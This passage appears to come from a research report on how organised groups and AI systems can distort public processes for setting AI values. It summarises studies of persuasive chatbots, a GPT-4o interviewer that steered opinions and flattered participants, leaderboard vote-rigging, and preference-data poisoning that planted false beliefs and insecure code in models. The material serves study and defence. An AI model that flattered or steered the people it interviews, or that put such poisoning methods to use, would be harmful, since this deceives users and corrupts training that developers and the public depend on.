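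The models' advantage over human debaters came from volume. A debater took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while a model wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so a length limit reduces a chatbot's influence but leaves it substantial. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

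The effect fades over time. Among 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to almost nothing. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

Because persuasion fades, the timing of a decision matters. A 15-minute online process that records people's answers as soon as a conversation ends is exposed to the full effect. An assembly that meets over several months is less affected, unless the persuader comes back shortly before the final vote. Asking participants to confirm their answers a month later would remove perhaps half of the effect or more, but would lose those who don't reply. Persuasion can also change what people do, as well as what they tell researchers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political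 actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions, and voting in an online consultation takes about as much effort.

### When the interviewer is a model

A chatbot interviewer supplied by the convener talks to every participant, while an outside chatbot has to find them first. The interviewer could influence participants even if it is not designed to persuade them.

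Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied 616 British adults. Most of them had a spoken conversation of up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. For some of them, the chatbot was instructed to hold one of the two positions, though not to persuade, and for others it had no position. A control group recorded their own views without a chatbot. Everyone rated their view on an 11-point scale before and after.

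| Position given to the chatbot | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

The chatbot that was given no position shifted people's views about as far as the one told to hold the less congenial position, but in the opposite direction. The likely cause is a leaning that GPT-4o picked up in training, since nobody had attacked the chatbot by prompt injection or any other means.

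A shift of 0.37 is about 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, and it applies to everyone the model interviews. If a bloc's own chatbot reached a tenth of the participants and moved each of them by 12.9 points, the average across all participants would move by only 1.3 points, about a third as much as the supposedly neutral interviewer moved it.

Participants are unlikely to notice such steering. Frantzi and colleagues found flattery or excessive agreement in 98% of conversations with the neutral version of the chatbot. Participants who received this treatment felt that the chatbot shared their views and found it more persuasive, but the treatment had no measurable link with how far their opinions moved. The check in the moral graph trial relied on participants' satisfaction with their values cards, so it could not have detected this kind of steering.

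The study covered one topic and one model, which has since been retired. There may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, in which case some of the shift would be ordinary learning. But a convener could not tell learning from bias by looking at the final answers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) observes that studies of AI interviewers have mostly judged the quality of what the interviewers collect. If a developer's own model does the interviewing, its leanings can end up in the developer's next model, as can the answers of AI agents on a survey panel.

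Models that chair group discussions have had more mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), small groups divided real money between charities. One version of the AI facilitator lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points without bringing the groups any closer to agreement. Participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator steered most.

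In Alsobay's *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), 281 groups (1,475 participants) chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither human nor AI facilitation significantly changed the choice. The task had a best answer that depended on facts held by different members, so the result is weak evidence about questions of value. A closer comparison is *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), where people discussed policy after an AI had helped them reflect on it. Their opinions moved by 0.73 points in total, against 0.79 for a control group, though more of the movement came before the discussion. The paper raises the possibility that this early movement was the result of steering by the AI.

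Conveners can check for this kind of bias fairly easily by copying Frantzi and colleagues' design. They can ask each participant the main questions before and after the interview, and randomly assign some participants to a plain written form instead of the chatbot. If the two groups' answers change differently, the chatbot has affected the results. Comparing models from two developers would also help, although it would miss a bias that both models share.

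### How far deliberation protects

Supporters of citizens' assemblies can fairly object that these experiments left out the deliberation an assembly is meant to provide. Each participant talked to one persuader and heard no opponent reply, whereas assembly members hear and question both sides and have weeks to think. Members are also few and known to the organisers, which is how the French committee could notice the activists and intervene. Random selection keeps a lobby from choosing the members. The New South Wales jurors weighed the industry's interests fairly even after the industry had walked out, although one jury of 11 is weak evidence.

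But an assembly's small size also helps lobbies. Before members are drawn, a lobby has to persuade the country to shift the sample. Once they are drawn, it can shift 5% of a 150-member assembly by persuading about eight people, who may all be staying at the same hotel. Keeping members' names private until the end would help, but the French organisers wanted members to talk to the press and politicians, because a forum has little influence if nobody has heard of it. By the end, about 50 accounts run by members were active on social media.

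It is less clear that deliberation weakens the appeal of slogans. Ireland's Institute of Public Administration (IPA) argues, plausibly but without testing the claim, that deliberation can reveal how people's preferences are connected to sectional interests. In 2002, Hendriks cited growing evidence that participants change their views during deliberation, often towards more social and environmental policies. But people who change their minds do not necessarily become harder to manipulate, and an interest group on the losing side will say that the briefing papers caused the change.

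The persuasion experiments give a reason to doubt that deliberation protects participants from influence, because long conversations full of apparent facts moved people more than short messages did. Deliberation may well replace slogans with information, but whoever supplies the information then gains influence. Prior knowledge of the subject helped a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones.

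*Citizen's Climate Convention* (2020), from Terra Nova, a think tank whose director co-chaired the French convention, recommends writing several safeguards into law, including independent organisers and access to a range of information. Members also need to be able to tell which of that information is true. The convention's original budget set aside 34% for facilitation and 1.8% for expertise, which then meant a few fact-checkers to answer members' questions. An assembly on AI values whose members can consult a chatbot between sessions would need to spend much more on fact-checking.

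## Strategic and poisoned votes

An organised group can sometimes gain more by choosing carefully how its own members vote than by persuading other participants, which is slow. Members may vote insincerely or plant ratings in the data that a developer trains on. The effect of either tactic depends on how the process combines the answers. The evidence comes from voting theory and from experiments on chatbot rankings and small language models, not from processes that set AI values.

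### Why insincere votes can pay

Suppose 100 people vote on what a chatbot should do when a user asks for its opinion on an election. Forty-five want it to give an opinion, 29 want it to set out both sides, and 26 want it to refuse but would prefer both sides to an opinion. If everyone votes for their first choice and the option with the most votes wins, the chatbot gives its opinion. But if the 26 vote for setting out both sides instead, that option wins with 55 votes, and they get their second choice rather than their last.

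With a runoff between the top two options, the 26 who prefer refusing would no longer have a reason to vote for something else. If everyone votes honestly, refusing drops out, and setting out both sides beats giving an opinion by 55 to 45. But the 45 who prefer giving an opinion now have a reason to vote dishonestly. If four of them vote for refusing in the first round, the count is 41 for an opinion, 30 for refusing and 29 for both sides, so both sides drops out. In the runoff the four vote for giving an opinion, which beats refusing by 74 to 26.

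The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that under any rule that picks a single winner, some voter can sometimes gain by lying unless one fixed voter always decides. The result applies when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. With only two options, majority rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their views, because voting against the option you prefer can never help it win.

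The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that opportunities to lie exist, but not that they are common or easy to use. The four voters in the runoff needed to know roughly how everyone else would vote. If 17 of the 45 had done the same, their own favourite would have dropped out. Organisation helps because a group can poll the other voters and tell the right number of members to switch.

People in a Polis conversation vote on one statement at a time, but a convener who keeps the statements with the highest agreement, as Anthropic's team did in 2023, makes the statements compete for places. This can give people a reason to vote against statements they agree with. Suppose one place is left, and statement Y has the support of 112 of its 140 voters while statement X has 110 of 140. If three people who agree with both but prefer X vote against Y, Y falls to 109 and X takes the place. A fixed threshold,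 such as 75% agreement, would remove this incentive, as long as nobody's view of one statement depends on whether another is included.

### Mean against median

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. A strategyproof rule does exist when the options lie along a line and every voter prefers options nearer to their favourite. The three chatbot behaviours run from most to least forthcoming, and all 100 voters in the example fit this pattern. If the convener lines the voters up by favourite and picks the middle voter's choice, the chatbot sets out both sides. The 45 who want an opinion cannot pull the result towards them by lying, because they are already at that end of the line. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out the conditions for rules of this kind in 1980.

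The same reasoning applies to ratings. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how readily a chatbot should share political opinions. If 90 people say 4 and a bloc of 10 says 10, the mean is 4.6 and the median is 4. If the bloc's members really think 6, their honest ratings would give a mean of 4.2, so exaggerating triples their effect on the mean but doesn't change the median. Using the mean also gives everyone else a reason to exaggerate. The other 90 could bring the mean back to 4 by all reporting about 3.3, but then none of the ratings would be honest.

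When honest views are spread out, a bloc can move the median, but its size limits how far. If 90 people rate honestly and a bloc of 10 all give the top rating, the median of the 100 ratings is about the 50th-lowest honest rating, or the 56th percentile of honest opinion. In general, a bloc that supplies a share *b* of the ratings can push the median to the percentile 50/(1 − *b*) of honest opinion.

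| Bloc's share of all ratings | Highest percentile of honest views the median can reach |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53rd |
| 10% | 56th |
| 20% | 63rd |
| 30% | 71st |
| 40% | 83rd |
| 50% | 100th |

A bloc can sometimes move the median more than the mean. If honest ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the 10% bloc moves the median from 5 to about 5.6 and the mean only to 5.5. The gap is much larger when opinion is split into two camps. Suppose 46 people say 2 and 44 say 8, so the median is 2 and the mean is 4.9. If ten more people say 8, the median rises to 8 and the mean only to 5.2. Political campaigns tend to care about such divisive questions, so a convener should look at the spread of answers in a pilot before choosing between the median and the mean.

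### Raters who exaggerate

Developers who use RLHF add up people's preferences without holding a vote. They usually score answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks answer A over answer B with probability e^a/(e^a + e^b), where a and b are the answers' scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier proof that fitting this model to the choices of people who disagree amounts to a Borda count. In that count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it.

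The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank A above B, the other 45 rank B above A, and everybody puts C last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 155 points and B gets 145. If 11 of B's supporters falsely put A behind C, A falls to 144 and B wins, although most voters prefer A. If all 100 voters put their favourite's main rival last, C would get 100 points and finish ahead of B, with 90, although everyone really ranks C last.

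*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harm such tactics could do in RLHF. In its model, *k* raters each compare many pairs of answers. Each rater's values are weights on known features of an answer, such as directness or warmth, and a strategic rater chooses as if their weights were different. Training aims to maximise the raters' average benefit.

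One of their examples has only two raters, one who cares only about directness and one who cares only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ on directness and zero on warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth ½ + ½ = 1 and B is worth ¾, so the model learns to give A. But if the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as they like directness, A seems worth nothing to them, its total falls to ½, and the model learns to give B. The first rater's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to zero.

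Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in one existing method for combining raters with different values, a single strategic rater can make the result almost worthless by claiming a strong preference about a feature that matters to nobody. This is a worst case built for a proof, so it does not mean that one dishonest rater among a thousand would ruin a chatbot.

They also prove that any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of raters. They treat each possible behaviour of the model as a candidate in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed behaviours. If it follows one rater out of ten and the other nine want something else, it may deliver only a tenth of the possible benefit. If it chooses between two behaviours, both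 might be useless to everyone.

The algorithm gets around this by combining a median with extra assumptions. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight for each feature. A rater who claims an enormous weight on warmth therefore counts as just one more person above the median. The algorithm then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic reading of those medians. It is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates leave some room to gain by lying, but the possible gain halves each time the number of comparisons per rater quadruples.

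Several conditions limit its use. The model must be able to change each feature independently of the others, which is impossible in the two-rater example, where a more direct answer is less warm. Chatbots often face such trade-offs, for instance between caution and helpfulness. Each rater must also make many comparisons, covering a wide range of possible behaviour. Part of the error bound grows with the number of raters, and keeping that part constant when the number of raters doubles requires four times as many comparisons from each. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey judged 5 to 20 prompts each, far too few to estimate one person's weights on dozens of features.

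### When RLHF rewards honesty

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that ordinary RLHF can approach a strategyproof rule. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. They prove that, on average, the trained model behaves like a lottery that draws one of the raters who judged each question and gives the answer that rater chose. Raters gain nothing by lying in such a lottery, because a rater who is drawn gets the answer they chose.

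The result has two main conditions. The training questions must have the same mix as the questions users later ask, and raters must make no errors in choosing the answer they prefer.

Raters' errors show how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who slightly prefers an answer might pick it 55% of the time, while one who strongly prefers it picks it almost every time. RLHF learns from these frequencies, so a rater with a weak preference can exaggerate it by picking the same answer every time. Their influence is proportional to how far the frequency is from 50%, so moving from 55% to 100% makes it ten times as large. If raters make no errors, they already pick their preferred answer every time and cannot exaggerate. They can then misreport only by picking the answer they like less, which works against them.

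The two papers are compatible because they let raters lie about different things. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate how strongly each rater feels, so a rater can gain by exaggerating. In the limit that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, the data contain only the direction of each preference.

They also agree that a rule that ignores strength of preference cannot protect a few people who care a great deal from a majority that barely cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery of this kind can lose almost all of the possible benefit in such cases. They found only limited losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where such extreme patterns did not arise.

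A strategyproof rule guarantees only that one person acting alone cannot gain by lying, so it offers less protection against groups than its name suggests. In the lottery, a bloc that supplies 10% of the comparisons on a question decides the answer 10% of the time without lying. Two people can also gain by trading votes. Suppose they disagree on two questions, and one person cares ten times as much about the first question as the second, while the other person has the opposite priorities. If each votes the other's way on the question they care less about, each gains ten times as much as they lose. Larger groups can make the same trade, and no record of the votes would show it.

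### Dishonest votes on chatbot rankings

Public chatbot leaderboards offer the most direct measurements of how many dishonest votes it takes to change a result based on preferences. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, anyone can type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as developers do with preference data in RLHF. A model's rank affects its developer's publicity and revenue, so there is a motive to cheat, although these sites measure quality rather than values.

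*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million real votes. An attacker first has to recognise which unnamed answers come from the target model, and simple software did this correctly more than 95% of the time. Moving a model one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, or about 0.2% of the total. Lower down, where models have fewer votes, 381 votes lifted the 129th-placed model four places.

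The site chooses models at random, so the attacker would have to submit about 206,000 questions to get those 3,127 useful votes. With no defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for software to recognise the model. Requiring people to log in, limiting votes per account and rejecting previously used questions would each raise the cost. The researchers estimate that preparing each new question would cost about $2.20, which would add roughly $450,000 to this attack.

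They also tested software that looks for unusual voters. It caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that did not include their target, but missed those who followed the published ranking on those pairs. The site could catch these attackers by publishing slightly wrong scores, because their votes would then copy the errors, but everyone else would get a less accurate ranking. The researchers conclude that defences can make an attack more expensive but not rule one out, since a rich attacker could hire enough people to vote. Chatbot Arena's operators, who worked with them on the defences, knew of no real attempt.

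Careless voters can do similar damage. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two of three models by five places. Random votes are hard to remove because each one looks like an honest vote between two equally good answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that deleting a carefully chosen 0.003% of votes could change the top of a ranking. This is better evidence of how close the leading models were than of how easily an outsider could cheat, since outsiders cannot delete votes. A convener who keeps a fixed number of principles will face similarly close results, because the last principle kept may have only a few more votes than the first one rejected.

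An attacker can promote a target model without voting on it. Because the Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, a vote between two other models can raise the target's rank. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes raised many models by two or three places, and up to 10,000 raised some by as many as 20.

Other attacks in the same study needed no insincere votes. Adding up to ten copies of a third model that usually loses to the target model but beats its rivals raised some targets by up to 15 places. Asking questions only in a language that suited the target also gained up to 15 places, and as few as 500 such questions changed some rankings. Together, the two tactics lifted one model by 45 places. In a public-input process, the nearest equivalents would be submitting many near-identical proposals and having a group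 rate only the questions on which its preferred answers look good. Checking whether people vote sincerely would not detect either tactic.

The number of votes needed rose roughly in proportion to the total, so the bloc's share of the votes mattered more than its size, as in an open call. Fleisig and colleagues did not manipulate any live rankings, and they assumed that the attacker could identify the models.

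They also tried a version of the Borda count that gives extra weight to wins by models that already do well, whereas the ordinary count gives every step up a ranking the same value. This cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. In the Pacific island state of Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, political scientists have documented both strategic voting and the nomination of extra candidates. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, another Pacific island state, which uses a version that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point and so on.

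### Planted ratings in training data

False ratings in training data can change how a model behaves, whereas false votes on a leaderboard change its ranking. By 2024, researchers had shown that corrupted preference data could plant unwanted behaviour in a model. Most of those early attacks were designed for an attacker who, unlike an ordinary user, controlled both the question and the answers.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker only a text box and a thumbs-up button, the same tools any chatbot user has. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false claim, and gave a thumbs-up when it did. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones and used them all to train open models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

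In one experiment, 10% of 2,000 ratings promoted a made-up animal. When asked a multiple-choice question about it, the trained model picked the false description 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before. In a second experiment, 100 planted ratings supported fake financial news. Even when the researchers mixed in 10,000 honest ratings, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no planted ratings. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the attack.

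The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them planted, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. When the researchers planted half of 10,000 ratings, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure computer code was an exception, appearing in 60% of written solutions after only 200 planted ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, value specifications may be more exposed than facts, though the experiments did not test this. Models can already do most of what such specifications govern, such as taking sides or refusing.

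The training method also mattered. The figures above come from a method that learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the false choice appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of written ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but judging by these figures, DPO was considerably more resistant.

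The fake-news study concludes that the number of planted ratings matters more than their share, which seems to contradict the leaderboard results. The likely explanation is that votes on a leaderboard all concern the same models, while ratings in training data cover thousands of subjects. Almost none of the 10,000 honest ratings concerned the fake news, so few of them counteracted the planted ones. The share would probably matter again on a question that many people rate. A developer should therefore count how many different people rated each topic, as well as the total number of ratings. A bloc with 1% of all ratings could still supply most of those on a narrow subject, such as how a chatbot describes one industry.

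Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, and they could not examine the safeguards that commercial developers use. They cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or excessively flattering, as an example of how learning from users' feedback can be risky even without an attacker.

Attackers can also corrupt preference data without adding to it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one. A dishonest contractor could do this, as could hired raters who agreed to reverse their answers to certain questions.

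Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence that does not require knowing which labels are false. In the simplified models they analyse, flipping a label does more harm the more the two answers differ. The developer can therefore calculate before training which pairs could do the most damage, and remove them or give them less weight.

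The defence was tested on 160,000 pairs from an existing dataset, with 48,000 labels flipped. The test measured how far the trained model's choices strayed from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the most potential for damage, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and giving them less weight cut it to 0.064. When the attacker chose flips to steer the model towards a particular goal, the defences cut the distance by only 5% to 9% relative to a standard method of limiting how far training moves a model.

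Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels as a severe test, not as an estimate of real attacks. With fewer flipped labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it also discards honest data. It removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which are probably the most informative pairs in a dataset about values. The developer also has to estimate the number of false labels in advance, much as a convener who raises a voting threshold has to estimate the number of fake participants.

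### Quadratic votes and unequal power

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone has the same number of votes. Some proposals for public control of AI instead borrow from online organisations whose members spend tokens on the options they support. An organised group can then gain influence by acquiring tokens as well as by recruiting people.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues paid 114 Americans $30 each to use Inclusive.AI, a platform the researchers had built. Participants discussed, first with an AI and then in a group, how a chatbot had interpreted a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They then voted on four ways to change the model. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two voting methods, with tokens either divided equally or split so that a fifth of the participants held 80% of them.

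Under weighted voting, each token is one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so two votes for an option take four tokens and three take nine. This lets people show that they care a great deal about something, but each extra vote takes more tokens than the last.

Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of rich voters without removing it. Suppose 20 people hold 40 tokens each and 80 people hold 2.5 each. Under weighted voting, the 20 control 80% of the votes. Under quadratic voting, if everyone spends all their tokens on one option, each of the 20 has about 6.3 votes and each of the 80 has about 1.6. The 20 then have half of the votes, which is still two and a half times their share of the population.

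| Average share of a participant's tokens | Keep the model as it is | Give more specific facts | Add user feedback | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal power | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

More specific facts were the top choice in all four groups. Sharma and colleagues conclude that concentrated power influenced the outcome, but the table is weak evidence for this. Its figures weight every participant equally, however many tokens each held, so they reflect what people wanted more than which option would have won. With about 30 people per group and wide differences between them, chance could easily explain the gap between 43% and 33%.

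Participants' opinions of the process varied less, with average ratings close to 4 out of 5 under every arrangement. The highest, 4.17, was for quadratic voting with unequal power, although participants rated political equality higher when everyone had the same number of tokens. People who enjoy taking part may not object much to a rule that gives a fifth of them most of the power, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether a group has captured the process.

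Nobody in the experiment tried to manipulate the vote. An attempt might have exposed a weakness in quadratic voting. Someone with 100 tokens can buy ten votes for an option, but the same tokens spread over 100 accounts can buy 100 votes. Quadratic voting therefore depends heavily on checking that each participant is a separate person.

Identity checks would not stop real people from trading votes. Suppose two people each have 100 tokens and care about different proposals. If each spends all their tokens on their own proposal, each proposal gets ten votes. If both split their tokens evenly between the two, each proposal gets about 14. In the same way, a hundred people with a hundred different causes could raise the support for each cause from 10 votes to 100, with no fake accounts or extra tokens. A participant outside the arrangement would need 10,000 tokens to cast 100 votes for one proposal.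 A convener could try to counter such deals by looking for people who keep supporting the same proposals and giving their joint support less weight, an idea closely related to bridging.

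## Rules that require agreement between opposed groups

Bridging ranks proposals by the support they get from people who usually disagree, instead of by total support, so a bloc gains little by turning up in large numbers. Suppose 600 participants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and a statement has the support of 95% of A and 20% of B. It passes a majority vote with 65% overall. If A recruits another 500 people who all agree, overall support rises to 77%. But a rule that multiplies the two groups' agreement rates scores the statement at about 0.19 both before and after the recruits arrive, because they can only raise A's rate, which was already close to its maximum. To raise the score much further, A has to win over some of B or appear to have done so.

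The two best-known bridging systems are Polis, whose formula Anthropic used to choose the principles in its 2023 experiment, and Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system. Published attacks mostly concern Community Notes, so the case against the Polis rule rests on calculations from its formula rather than on experiments.

### How Polis finds groups and scores agreement

Polis stores each participant's votes as a row of numbers, with one column per statement. It compresses these rows into positions on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together. It then uses the k-means method to divide the participants into groups. K-means places a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

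The number of groups must be chosen before such a rule can be applied. Polis tries several numbers and compares the results by the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to detect groups, and defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, though limited in the patterns it can find.

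Polis measures bridging with a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement, as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), and multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate, and they matter little once a group has cast a hundred votes. Passes count as votes, so people who pass because they don't understand a statement lower its score as much as people who disagree with it.

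If a statement's score is the product of two groups' agreement rates, 75% agreement in each group gives 0.56, while 95% in one and 40% in the other gives only 0.38. A statement that both groups mostly support therefore scores higher than one that only one group strongly supports.

In Anthropic's experiment, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64. Huang and colleagues limited the selection to 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in each.

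Huang and colleagues excluded two nearly opposite statements for lack of consensus, one that would have had the AI put the common good before individual rights and another that would have had it put individual liberty before collective welfare. A bloc on either side would therefore have struggled to get its version in, as the rule intends. But the constitution then gave no direct answer on which should come first, so the model's behaviour depended on its other principles and the rest of its training.

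### Sixty people with a veto

Bridging makes it easy to block a statement but hard to insert one that one side dislikes. The figures in the following example are invented, and the arithmetic is not from Huang and colleagues. Suppose everyone in two groups of 500 votes on every statement, and the cut-off is 0.723. A bloc of 60 then joins. All of its members agree with statements the bloc supports, and 5% agree with statements it opposes.

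| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Bloc as a third group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular statement, no bloc | 90% | 85% | | 0.765 |
| Bloc opposes it and counts as part of B | 90% | 76% | | 0.69 |
| Bloc opposes it and counts as its own group | 90% | 85% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Weaker statement, no bloc | 60% | 60% | | 0.36 |
| Bloc supports it and counts as part of B | 60% | 64% | | 0.39 |
| Bloc supports it and counts as its own group | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0.36 |

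The bloc can defeat a statement that seven in eight people support, but it can barely raise one that three in five support. Thirty committed opponents in group B would be enough to push the popular statement below the cut-off. Getting the weaker one above it would take about 1,670 supporters, split between the two groups, which is more than the number of real participants.

The veto is deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that a single small group united against a statement can deny it a high score even when every other group supports it unanimously. This protects, for example, a religious minority from a principle that everyone else finds harmless. But because the formula uses only votes, it gives the same protection to an industry that wants no rule about its products.

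Blocking a principle is most useful to a group that already likes how the model behaves. If participants proposed that a chatbot should always disclose when a company has paid for a recommendation, advertisers would only need to keep that principle below the cut-off, not win support for the opposite one. Readers of the finished constitution could not tell that the principle had ever been popular.

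A bloc can, however, get statements near the cut-off included with little effort. The median score in the 2023 experiment was 0.70, just below the cut-off of 0.723, so many statements must have been close to it. About 84% of each group would have agreed with a statement at the median, and it needed about 85%. A bloc could also push out a rival statement to make room for its own, since the number of places was fixed.

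Manipulation takes even fewer people when voting is sparse, because those who vote on every statement gain more weight, as AI agents would. Statements in the 2023 experiment received an average of at most about 140 votes, so another 60 people voting on all 275 would have cast about 30% of the votes on an average statement. If a statement had 140 ordinary votes, split evenly between the two groups, the numbers needed in the example would change as follows.

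| People needed, if each votes on everything | Everyone else votes on everything | Everyone else votes on about one statement in seven |
|---|---|---|
| To block the popular statement | 30 | 5 |
| To insert the weaker statement | about 1,670 | about 235 |

Five people could therefore veto a principle that hundreds of others would have supported. A cap of 38 votes per person, roughly the average in 2023, would raise the number of people needed for a veto to about 36.

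The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* acknowledges that there are several ways to game the software and says that many would be "trivial to detect" in the data. It does not describe them, to avoid speeding up an arms race. Sixty people who cast the same 275 votes would stand out, but five probably would not, since every conversation has a few enthusiasts who happen to agree.

The project also argues that a big turnout from one camp is not gaming, because the convener may know less about that camp than it thinks. This is a good reason to welcome the camp's statements and votes, but a weaker reason to let its turnout determine which of everyone else's statements are kept.

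### When the groups change, so do the scores

In the example, the bloc does far more damage as a third group than as part of group B, so the damage depends heavily on how the software groups participants. Polis can report between two and five groups. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations from their final votes and got a different number in 42 of them, with more groups in 33 and fewer in nine.

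The difference arises because Polis updates its groups continually during voting, starting each time from the previous groups, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. The published data leave out these intermediate steps, and Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the data. He does not claim that his own numbers are more correct.

A fixed cut-off becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. Taking the top 95 ideas, as Anthropic's team did, avoids part of this problem because a general fall in scores does not change the ranking. But a statement that only a newly added group dislikes would still fall in the ranking.

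A convener could make scores comparable across different numbers of groups by taking the geometric mean of the groups' rates instead of their product, but the bloc would keep its veto. If the 60 opponents formed a third group, the popular statement's geometric mean would still fall from 0.87 to 0.34.

The Anthropic data also suggest that an organised bloc might easily be counted as a group. Huang and colleagues measured how divided participants were on each statement with an index that is 0 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, the score for a statement with 85% agreeing, 10% disagreeing and 5% passing. With so little ordinary disagreement, 60 people voting in unison could create the clearest division among participants.

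Ignoring groups below a minimum size would remove that risk, but it would also remove protection for real minorities of the same size. A better check is to group the participants in several reasonable ways and see which statements pass each time. Anyone can do this for the 2023 constitution with the published votes and code. A convener who did it before publishing could look closely at any statement that passed or failed because of one small cluster.

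### How Community Notes looks for agreement

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold. The core of the system does not sort people into groups. It places every rater and every note on a single line, which in practice usually runs from the political left to the political right, and fits this equation to the ratings:

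predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous rater *u* is, f_u is the rater's position on the line and f_n is the note's position. The last term is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. X typically requires i_n to exceed 0.40.

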